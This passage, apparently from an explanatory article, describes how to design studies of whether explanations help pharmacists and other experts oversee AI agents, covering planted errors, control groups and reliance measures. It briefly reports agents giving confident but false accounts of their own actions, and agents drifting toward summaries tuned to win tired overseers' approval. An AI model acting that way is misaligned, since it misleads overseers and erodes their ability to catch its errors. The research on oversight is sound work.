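# Human studies of AI oversight: testing whether explanations help experts supervise AI agents

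## What human studies of AI oversight test

Human studies of AI oversight are experiments in which people supervise an AI system while researchers record which problems they catch, which they miss and how they respond. The studies mainly test whether explanations of the AI's work make people better supervisors.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to review the prescriptions of patients who are about to go home. For one patient, the agent halves the dose of gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain that leaves the body through the kidneys, and explains that a blood test shows poor kidney function. A pharmacist has to decide whether to approve the change. Poor kidney function is a valid reason to lower the dose, but the blood test dates from the day of admission, when the patient was dehydrated, and a later test in the same record is normal. A pharmacist who opens the lab results will restore the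 old dose, while one who reads only the explanation will probably approve the change. Imagine a study in which each pharmacist handles 40 such cases, 8 of which contain a planted error, a mistake the researchers inserted so that they can tell who catches it.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as software that plans and acts on its own to accomplish a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. This excludes chatbots that only answer questions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes the difference as the user handing over both the action and the discretion, meaning the judgment about how to do the task. The hospital's agent, for example, had to decide which blood test to use because nobody had specified one.

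The pharmacist is the overseer, the person who watches or reviews an agent's work and can accept, correct or stop it. An explanation is anything shown on the screen alongside the output to help the overseer judge it, such as reasons, highlighted evidence or a confidence score. A trace is the record of the steps the agent took, or of the steps it reports having taken, which may differ. An intervention is any act by the overseer that changes what the agent does, whether stopping it, correcting it, redirecting it or taking over. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when needed, and considers it effective when it makes harm rarer and less severe.

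### Before, during and after

Oversight can happen before the agent acts, while it acts, or after it has finished. The hospital might set limits beforehand, for instance by forbidding the agent to change blood thinner prescriptions or use test results more than two days old. A pharmacist might watch the agent work through the record and stop it if it uses the wrong test. Or the pharmacist might review the finished change, as in the gabapentin case.

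Which errors an overseer can catch depends on when they review the agent's work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agentic AI, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. For example, an overseer could rightly approve the plan "Adjust doses for kidney function", and the agent could still get a dose wrong. The survey adds that if an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person is merely being notified and has no control. Review after the agent has finished therefore has to happen before the patient takes the tablets.

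Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits and drafted plans with the agent beforehand, and they talked most about reviewing its output afterwards. They rarely watched it work. The researchers suspect this is because the developers split their projects into small tasks that agents finish quickly. If so, rarely watching the agent may work poorly on longer tasks. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so the study mostly describes developers at one well-equipped company.

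Researchers disagree about whether people should watch agents in real time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that monitoring an agent while it acts takes away the autonomy that makes it worth having, so people must instead supervise by specifying the task beforehand and inspecting the result afterwards. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so someone has to assess the work while it is under way. The pharmacist study would not settle this, because it tests review of finished work, and an explanation that helps there could easily be useless to someone watching an agent act.

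### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust in an AI agent is different from reliance on it. Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person does with the agent's output. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automated system and mean to use it but have no time to engage it. People also rely on systems they doubt, as when a pharmacist who is unsure about an agent's changes approves them because the queue is long. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people accepted and rejected.

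Setting that record against whether the AI was right gives four cells:

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (32 of the 40 cases) | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong (8 of the 40 cases) | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for the two kinds of failure. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits.

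If 8 of 40 changes are faulty, a pharmacist who accepts them all is right 80% of the time but catches no errors. Rejecting them all would catch every error but also discard 32 good changes. Because overall accuracy almost completely hides the first failure, researchers separately measure sensitivity (d′), which is how well a person tells faulty work from sound work, and the criterion, which is how much evidence of a fault that person needs before rejecting the work.

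Calibration, in Lee and See's sense, is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Trust that matches only on average is of little use for oversight. If an agent proposes 40 changes and a pharmacist correctly believes that four in five are right, but accepts four in five at random, the pharmacist will on average approve 6.4 of the 8 errors and reject 6.4 of the 32 sound changes. This pharmacist's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. For a study of oversight, then, trust calibration has to mean how closely trust and reliance follow the AI's correctness case by case. Explanations are supposed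 to make that possible by giving the overseer something that differs between the good cases and the bad ones. In 2004, Lee and See expected information about how automation works to improve trust, but thought that merely making it available would not be enough.

The table is a simplification. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance comes in degrees, and a pharmacist can correctly reject the agent's wrong dose but then enter a different wrong dose.

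### From explanation to action

The hope behind explanations is that the following happens:

1. The overseer reads the explanation.
2. The overseer understands it.
3. The overseer checks it against their own knowledge and the facts of the case.
4. The overseer chooses the right action.
5. The overseer acts in time to make a difference.

Each step can fail, starting with reading the agent's reasoning. Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at it, and the few who did mostly skimmed it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop attending to what they approve.

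How well overseers understand an explanation depends on their background. Gaube and colleagues list prior beliefs, experience and biases of judgment among the influences on how an overseer interprets a cue. One of the interviewed developers called their own grasp of agent-written code "very surface level" because they had not written it. An explanation may also be false, which careful reading can't fix. Another developer estimated that the agent was wrong 10% of the time about why it had done something, and sounded very confident when it was wrong. A pharmacist can completely understand a false explanation and still know nothing about how the agent arrived at the dose.

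In the gabapentin case, oversight fails at the checking step. The explanation is coherent and fits what any pharmacist knows about the drug, and the fault shows up only in the lab results. A pharmacist can quickly judge whether the reason makes sense, but has to open the record to check whether it is true of this patient. Several of the developers judged only whether the agent's plan made sense, and treated it as a faithful account of what the agent then did. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can anchor readers, pulling their judgment towards the AI's answer. If a fluent explanation persuades a pharmacist not to open the record, oversight is worse than if the pharmacist had seen only the change.

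An overseer who spots an error must also be able to act on it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four conditions that an effective overseer must meet: causal power over the system, epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A pharmacist who needs a doctor's signature to reverse a change lacks some causal power, and one whose manager counts cleared prescriptions may become less intent on catching errors. The means of intervening can also be poor. One developer found that redirecting an agent in the middle of a task did not bring it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A correction can also come too late. If the patient has already gone home with the tablets, the pharmacist can at best phone them.

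A study has to record more than the number of errors caught. If explanations don't change that number, the pharmacists may have ignored them, or they may have read every word and believed it, and these two problems need opposite remedies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, cognitive load (the demand on a person's attention and working memory) and how well things recover afterwards.

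### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The checking step relies on expertise, and an old argument holds that automation erodes it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary set of tasks they could not work out how to automate, including the hard ones. The operator has to monitor the system and take over when it is not working.

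Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. Physical skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge becomes harder to retrieve when it is rarely needed, and it develops only through use and feedback. An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore have lost much of that skill, and will have to step in when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out.

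Bainbridge cited research on vigilance showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The more serious problem, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task", is that the operator must check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes them better than the operator does. The operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear how useful that judgment is if human judgment was not good enough for the task in the first place.

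Two of Bainbridge's remarks in the paper apply directly to explanations. She argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. She also wondered how much operators would learn about a process from displays so well designed that they took no thought to understand. On this view, an explanation that saves the pharmacist effort today might leave the pharmacist somewhat less competent later.

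Bainbridge's five-page argument is about process control, and its half-hour limit applies to watching for rare events. A pharmacist who decides on 40 cases, one in five of them faulty, is doing something more active. A hospital whose agent makes one error in a thousand changes would be closer to Bainbridge's control room. The point about skill seems to me to carry over better to overseeing AI agents.

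Today's pharmacists learned to check doses by doing it themselves. Bainbridge described a similar situation in 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring the new automated systems. Some feared that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. A study that recruits experienced pharmacists now probably overestimates how well their successors will oversee AI.

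### Who assumes an effective overseer

Both law and company policy rely on human overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text as of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. These requirements cover much of the process from understanding an explanation to acting on it, but the article sets no test of whether overseers can actually do any of these things.

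These duties do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

Companies make the same assumption. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and the user can interrupt it. They reply that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press the button.

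Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that current agent design undermines the human overseer, a problem they describe as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising the agent, with more material than anyone can read, and the skills they need to judge it fade from disuse. They also describe a feedback loop. If tired people approve work quickly and developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may drift towards confident summaries that are easy to skim. Explanations would then get better at winning approval but not at exposing faults.

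The position paper considers the objection that better explanations, traces and logs will solve the problem. It partly agrees, but argues that using explanations requires the same skills that relying on agents erodes, and that explanations can increase unwarranted trust. Much of its evidence comes from related settings: developers' own reports, an EEG study of people writing essays with language models, and decades of research on older automation. The pharmacist study could test the claim about unwarranted trust in an afternoon, by comparing how many planted errors people approve with and without the agent's reasons. Testing the claim about fading skill would require following the same pharmacists for months.

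## Setting the task, the planted errors and the comparison groups

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers in the pharmacist study have to decide whether the pharmacists will watch the agent go through a patient's record, approve each action as the agent proposes it, or judge the finished prescription.

Live supervision is hard to standardise because the agent may behave differently for each pharmacist. Replaying a recording fixes this, but then the pharmacists can't redirect the agent. Approving single actions produces many decisions an hour, most of them trivial, and one bad early approval can spoil all the later steps. Judging finished work is the easiest to score because each case needs one decision and every pharmacist sees the same material.

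Human checking is also common in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems. Of these systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. If the pharmacists do badly, as Mitchell and colleagues would expect, the hospital has a reason to test live supervision next.

Each pharmacist in the study reviews 40 finished discharge prescriptions, and the agent has made one change to each. The screen shows the old prescription and the change, and a button opens the full patient record. The pharmacist can approve the change, restore the old prescription, enter a different one, or hold the prescription and query the doctor.

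Experts asked to check an AI's work tend to redo it themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which domain experts oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most of them began by grading the tests themselves and comparing marks. A pharmacist who works out every prescription from scratch may catch many errors, but the agent then saves no work and the explanation can do little to help or mislead. The instructions should therefore say that the job is to decide whether each change can go out, and the queue should be long enough that redoing everything is unattractive.

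### Cases with a known answer

Researchers can use errors the agent really made or construct their own. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) used real ones. In the study, 50 pharmacists checked photographs of dispensed pills with help from an image-recognition system that was right 98.5% of the time. The researchers didn't alter its outputs, but they included more of the cases it had got wrong, which lowered its accuracy in the experiment to about 79%. In 93% of the errors, the system had confused two pills of the same colour and shape. If the researchers had invented the errors, many would probably have been easier to spot.

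Researchers can study real errors only after somebody has found them. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) logged the errors in three live experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents, and recorded who introduced each error and who caught it. Such a log shows how real errors arise, but it omits errors that nobody noticed, so it can't be used to measure the share of errors that people catch.

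Constructed errors solve that problem, but if the researchers simply replace the agent's dose with a wrong one, the agent's explanation will still support the right one, and the mismatch will reveal the error. It is better to make the agent itself err. In the gabapentin case, the researchers can hide the later, normal kidney test from the agent, let it halve the dose and write its own reasons, and then show the pharmacists the complete record.

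A panel of three senior pharmacists, who take no further part in the study, then decides whether each of the agent's changes is sound. Each panelist first works through the record independently, without seeing the change, and writes down which prescriptions they would accept. The panelists then judge the change, discuss any disagreement, and drop the case if they still disagree. They need to check the 32 supposedly sound changes just as carefully, because if they missed a fault, the participating pharmacists who caught it would look as if they relied on the agent too little.

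In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) similarly kept only unambiguous reviews, because a decision can't be scored without a clear right answer. This leaves out the ambiguous cases that people face in the real job. Studying cases on which experts disagree requires another method, such as randomly assigning which answer the AI favors.

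A panel's verdict is still opinion. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a study of breast cancer screening, had stronger evidence of which mammograms showed cancer. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and the normal mammograms came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Evidence that strong is rarely available in pharmacy.

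The eight planted errors should differ in how visible they are and in how much harm they could do. The study uses two of each kind:

| | Serious harm possible | Lesser harm likely |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the change itself | Methotrexate, a drug for arthritis normally taken once a week, becomes a daily dose | The agent adds a laxative the patient already takes under another name |
| Visible only in the record | The agent stops a blood thinner because of a note written before surgery, though a later note says to restart it | The agent halves gabapentin because of an outdated kidney test |

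Some of the correct changes should resemble the faulty ones. If every kidney-related dose cut is wrong, pharmacists will learn to reject them.

Errors that look equally hard to researchers may not be equally hard for participants. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the checks provided. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, but the rate ran from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and piloting had not revealed the difference. The pharmacist study has too few errors of each kind to show much about kinds of error in general, but it can give every group the same errors.

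### How often the agent is wrong

An agent good enough for a hospital to use might get one change in a hundred wrong. If so, about two-thirds of pharmacists who each reviewed 40 changes would see no errors (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). If 8 errors are planted in each set of 40, 25 pharmacists are enough to produce 200 decisions on faulty changes.

The number of those decisions matters, and low overall accuracy does not guarantee that there will be enough. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested 30 pharmacists on pill checking and also cut the AI's accuracy to 79%. But most of the AI's errors were false alarms, and it approved a wrong drug in only 2 of 100 trials. The 15 pharmacists who saw the AI's level of uncertainty still rejected the wrong drug in 25 of 30 decisions (83.3%), against 23 of 30 (76.7%) for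 the 15 who did not.

A high error rate is a problem because people look harder for things they often find. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search displays for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

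Evans and colleagues found the same pattern in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms with known results, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancer cases from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. They also raised more false alarms there (27% against 20% in the clinic), though that difference could be due to chance. The pattern suggests that people become more inclined to let things pass when the thing they are looking for is rare.

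Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. Finding a fault in a prescription also depends more on reasoning than on visual search. The size of the effect may well be different for pharmacists, but a study with one faulty change in five will probably still make them look better at catching errors than they would be on the ward.

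Research on monitoring raises a similar concern for studies of live supervision, because people may detect failures better when they have no other tasks. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) used half-hour flight simulation sessions with one automation failure in each. People who handled all the flight tasks at once were more likely to catch a failure near the start than near the end, while people who only monitored the system did equally well in both periods. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh likewise found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. A pharmacist may therefore perform better in a quiet room with nothing else to do than on a ward with a ringing phone.

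The spacing of errors matters too. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the second figure as suggestive because it comes from only six people. The result is still a good reason to vary the order of cases between pharmacists, so that the same hidden error does not always follow an obvious one.

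One solution is to give each person a single rare event and recruit many people. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* used one system failure, at the end of the last of several drives. Of the 22 drivers, 19 intervened only after passing a speed limit sign, and two hit the obstacle. Using a single failure also avoids a problem raised in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, that people who repeatedly meet the same few failures become practised at handling them.

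For the pharmacists, this would mean 39 sound changes and one error near the end. Getting 200 decisions on faulty changes would take 200 pharmacists instead of 25, and researchers could compare groups but couldn't measure how well any individual tells good changes from bad. A sensible compromise is to compare the explanations in a main study with eight errors per pharmacist, then run a simpler second study with one error per pharmacist, drawn at random from the same eight. The second study gives a more realistic catch rate and tests whether the result depends on the error rate. It might, if pharmacists who rarely see an error stop opening the record and rely on the explanation.

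### Comparison groups

The researchers assign each pharmacist at random to one of five groups. Everyone reviews the same 40 patients and can open the full record.

| Group | What the screen adds to the old prescription | Contrast | What the contrast isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | Nothing | | |
| Output only | The agent's change | With expert alone | The effect of seeing the agent's proposal |
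| Explanation | The change and the agent's reasons | With output only | The whole effect of adding an explanation |
| Placebo | The change and an equally long, uninformative text | With explanation | The effect of what the explanation says, apart from its presence |
| Raw evidence | The change and the relevant results and notes, without comment | With explanation | Whether the agent's reasons do more than put the facts in view |

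The pharmacists working alone have no AI errors to catch, so they can be compared with the other groups only on whether the final prescription was right. The other groups can also be compared with each other on how many errors they caught and how many sound changes they rejected. Both counts are necessary because an explanation can make people accept more of the AI's changes, whether sound or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model.

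Many studies have compared people who get AI advice and an explanation with people who get no AI advice. That comparison cannot show that explanations help. Suppose pharmacists working alone get 28 of the 40 prescriptions right and the agent gets 32 right. A pharmacist who approves all the agent's answers will also get 32 right, so the explanation group could beat the unaided group by four cases even if the explanations did not help.

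In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people no AI, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation, and asked them to judge either people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. On the income task, people who saw a prediction were more accurate than people with no AI, whether or not the prediction came with an explanation, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the prediction-only group, a reader could reasonably have concluded that explanations improve decisions.

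The group working alone is still useful because it shows how much improvement is possible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines this as Δ = R − R₀, where R₀ is the expected score from always following the person or the AI, whichever is better overall, and R is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who uses the available information to choose between them case by case. In the example, R₀ is 32 out of 40. If unaided pharmacists would get 6 of the agent's 8 incorrect prescriptions right, R is at most 38, so an explanation that only helps people choose between the two can add at most six correct prescriptions. If they would get none of the 8 right, such an explanation can't improve the score and the study isn't worth running. Bansal and colleagues deliberately left room for improvement by choosing cases on which the AI was about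 as accurate as people.

The placebo group is there because the mere presence of an explanation can change how people feel about a system. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people learned to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits. One group practised without explanations, another with placebo explanations that contained no new information, and another with useful explanations. Participants found the useful and placebo explanations equally satisfying. In a later test without help, those who had seen useful explanations made smaller errors than the placebo group, but not significantly smaller than those who had seen none. A study therefore needs to compare useful explanations with both placebo explanations and no explanations.

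The placebo has to match the real explanation in length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The placebo explanation should be true but empty. It should say that the agent reviewed the patient's medicines, diagnoses and test results, compared them with prescribing guidance and adjusted the prescription, using the same layout and medical vocabulary as the real explanations. Reusing an explanation from a different case would be easier, but pharmacists would notice at once that it was about another patient and start distrusting everything. The researchers can test the placebo by asking a few other pharmacists to pick out the faulty changes, once with the text on the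 screen and once without it, and checking that they do equally well both times.

A comparison group that gets the raw evidence instead of an explanation is the one most likely to show that the explanation adds little. Guo and colleagues note that an explanation gives an ideal decision-maker no information beyond the case and the AI's recommendation, because it is derived from them. A real pharmacist may still benefit from having the right lab result pointed out, but a plain list of recent lab results might help just as much. Guo and colleagues' argument is weaker for agents, because an explanation or a trace may contain facts about what the agent did that aren't in the patient's record.

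If the agent chooses which evidence to show, the gabapentin screen will contain only the outdated kidney test. Researchers who pick the result that exposes the error do the pharmacist's job of finding it. A fixed rule, such as showing every kidney test from the current stay whenever the agent cites kidney function, avoids both problems.

Explanations also usually repeat some of the evidence, so comparing an explanation with the evidence does not quite isolate the effect of the agent's reasoning. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, instead compared the data alone with the same data plus an explanation, although their judges were language models. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) also included a condition with both retrieved passages and an explanation. A pharmacist study with enough people should add a group that sees both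 the evidence and the explanation. It could also add a group that sees the agent's trace, which *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested.

Testing each pharmacist in several conditions would require fewer participants, but reviewing a patient once would influence how they review that patient again. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* avoided this by using different medications with and without AI help, but one set may have been harder. Steyvers and colleagues rotated explanation styles across questions, so that no one saw the same question twice and each question appeared about equally often in every style. With only eight errors per pharmacist, rotation would leave one or two errors in each condition, so separate groups are simpler here.

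### Realism, honesty and safety

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a person secretly prepares or performs what participants believe is the system's work. This lets researchers test an agent that does not exist yet, or make a real one behave identically for everyone. Bansal and colleagues used a version of this method for law school admission questions, in which one of the researchers wrote the explanations because they had no automated method that produced reasonable ones.

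The pharmacist study needs only limited simulation. The researchers run the agent beforehand, store its changes and explanations, and replay them. They should not polish the explanations, because the real agent's fluency is part of what they are testing. If pharmacists can question the agent, a hidden person could answer from a script. But that person may be slower or more sensible than the agent, and the results would then describe how pharmacists supervise the person rather than the agent.

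Time limits can determine the result. Participants in the programming study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A strict limit per case would also penalise whichever group has the most to read. A fairer method is to time pharmacists at their normal work, use those times to set one limit for the whole queue, and let participants divide the time among the cases.

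Stakes are harder to reproduce. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that they put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". Pay can help, but paying per correct decision would give a pharmacist who approves everything 80% of the maximum. Bansal and colleagues added bonuses for accuracy above 90% and 95%. Their AI was right 84% of the time on the review tasks, so participants could not earn the bonuses by always agreeing with it. The pharmacists should lose more pay for missing a dangerous error than for missing a duplicate laxative. The payment rules must be the same in every group, since they can change what people find. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets.

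Participants' beliefs about a system also affect how they judge it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviewed 27 publications and concluded that expectations can bias people's evaluations of technology. Every group that sees the agent's work should therefore read the same description of the agent. In that description, the researchers can truthfully state that the agent makes mistakes and that they chose the cases, without revealing how many are faulty.

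Immediate feedback gives participants much more information. Kim and colleagues told pharmacists after each AI-assisted trial whether they and the AI had been right. This suits a study of how trust changes, but not a study of ordinary oversight, where a pharmacist may never hear about a missed error. In the programming study, participants saw their results halfway through, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. One said that seeing the results made them suspect "there might be a trap in the questions" and check more thoroughly.

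Planting errors and showing empty explanations both involve some deception, so an ethics board should approve the plan, and participants should consent to the researchers withholding some details. At the end, the researchers first ask the pharmacists what they suspected, because their answers are no longer useful once they know about the deception. The researchers then reveal the planted errors and any empty explanations, offer to delete the participant's data, and give the correct prescriptions so that nobody goes back to work thinking the agent's wrong dose was right.

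If the study takes place during live work, no planted error may reach a patient. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names and identification numbers and kept them out of official reports. The 14 radiologists had consented in writing to the study, but they learned that a case was an insert only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. Each radiologist saw about eight inserts over the nine months.

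A hospital could do the same with invented patients whose prescriptions the dispensary cannot fill. It should never plant an error in a real patient's prescription and rely on a later check to remove it. Invented patients still take time away from real ones, which limits how many the hospital can ethically add. If a researcher sees a pharmacist approve a real error by the agent, the researcher must step in, even though this spoils the data point.

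### Signs of a failed design

| How the design fails | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| A planted error is too easy or too hard | Nearly everyone catches it, or nearly everyone misses it, in every group |
| The panel got a case wrong | Experienced pharmacists reject a "sound" change and give the same good reason |
| A planted error looks artificial | Pharmacists reject it without opening the record that contains the proof |
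| Pharmacists redo the work instead of overseeing it | They take as long per case as the group working alone and hardly look at the explanation |
| Pharmacists expect traps | They reject more and more sound changes, especially after catching an error |
| Too few decisions involve a wrong approval by the AI | One or two answers would reverse the result, as in the trial by Lester and colleagues |
| The benefit comes from the AI's advice alone | The explanation group beats the experts working alone, but not the output-only group |
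| The placebo gives something away | The placebo group separates faulty from sound changes better than the output-only group |
| The time limit is too tight | Misses pile up in the last cases, most of all in the groups with more to read |
| Approving everything pays | Approvals are fast and almost universal, even for the methotrexate error |

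## Measuring trust calibration

Many researchers measure trust with a questionnaire. Participants rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the ratings. Suppose the pharmacists who see explanations average 5.5 and those who see only the agent's changes average 4.5. The extra trust helps if pharmacists without explanations reject too many sound changes, but hurts if they already approve too many faulty ones. The questionnaire can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure whether the agent was right.

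Stated trust can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI. Average trust was 4.45 among people who saw only the AI's verdict and 4.40 among those who also saw an explanation showing which words had influenced it. But when the AI correctly contradicted their first answer, people who saw explanations switched to the right answer 38.9% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the others.

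In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 people each read an AI's reasoning about a moral question. In some versions, the researchers had inserted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. People who trusted the AI more also agreed more with its verdict (r = 0.82) and were less likely to report an error in its reasoning (r = −0.45). The negative correlation is partly reassuring, since anyone who notices an error should trust the AI less. Confident wording made participants report errors less often but left their trust ratings unchanged, which is more worrying for anyone who measures trust with questionnaires.

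Trust scales predict some behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust scale explained 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice, though following advice is good only when the advice is right.

Asking about trust after every case seems closer to what a study of oversight needs. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) did this with 30 pharmacists across 100 AI-assisted pill checks. Trust fell when the AI approved a wrong drug, and it fell further among pharmacists who could see a plot of the AI's uncertainty. But the pharmacists gave each rating after learning whether the bottle was correctly filled, so the ratings show how they reacted to known errors, whereas an overseer has to become suspicious before anyone reveals the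 answer. The plot also raised final trust, although the reported p-value of .04 is correct only for a one-sided test.

It is better to ask a question that has a right answer. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) asked people for estimates of an AI's accuracy, which the researchers could compare with its real performance. The pharmacists could likewise estimate how many of the 40 changes were faulty, and they should also estimate how many they judged correctly themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely too little on an AI. A tutorial corrected their self-assessments but did not change their stated trust in the AI. Even a pharmacist who correctly estimates that eight changes were faulty may have approved all eight of them.

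### Counting wrong decisions

Case-by-case calibration has to come from decisions. Approving a change counts as acceptance. Restoring the old prescription, entering a different one or holding the prescription counts as rejection. The two basic measures are then:

Overreliance rate = faulty changes accepted ÷ all faulty changes

Underreliance rate = sound changes rejected ÷ all sound changes

Studies often report only some of the measures needed to assess trust calibration. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of whether people relied on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. If a study reports only overreliance, an explanation can look helpful when it has only made people reject more of the AI's advice, whether or not that advice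 is correct.

Accuracy can mislead in the other direction. Suppose two similar groups of experts review the same 100 cases, 20 of which are faulty, and only one group sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases rejected, of 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Sound cases rejected, of 80 | 8 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 83% |
| Overreliance rate | 50% | 65% |
| Underreliance rate | 10% | 5% |
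| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| Total cost, if a missed error costs 20 times a needless rejection | 208 | 264 |

The experts with explanations wrongly rejected four fewer sound cases but missed three more faulty ones, so accuracy rose. Anyone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped slightly.

Similarly, explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

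### Sensitivity and criterion

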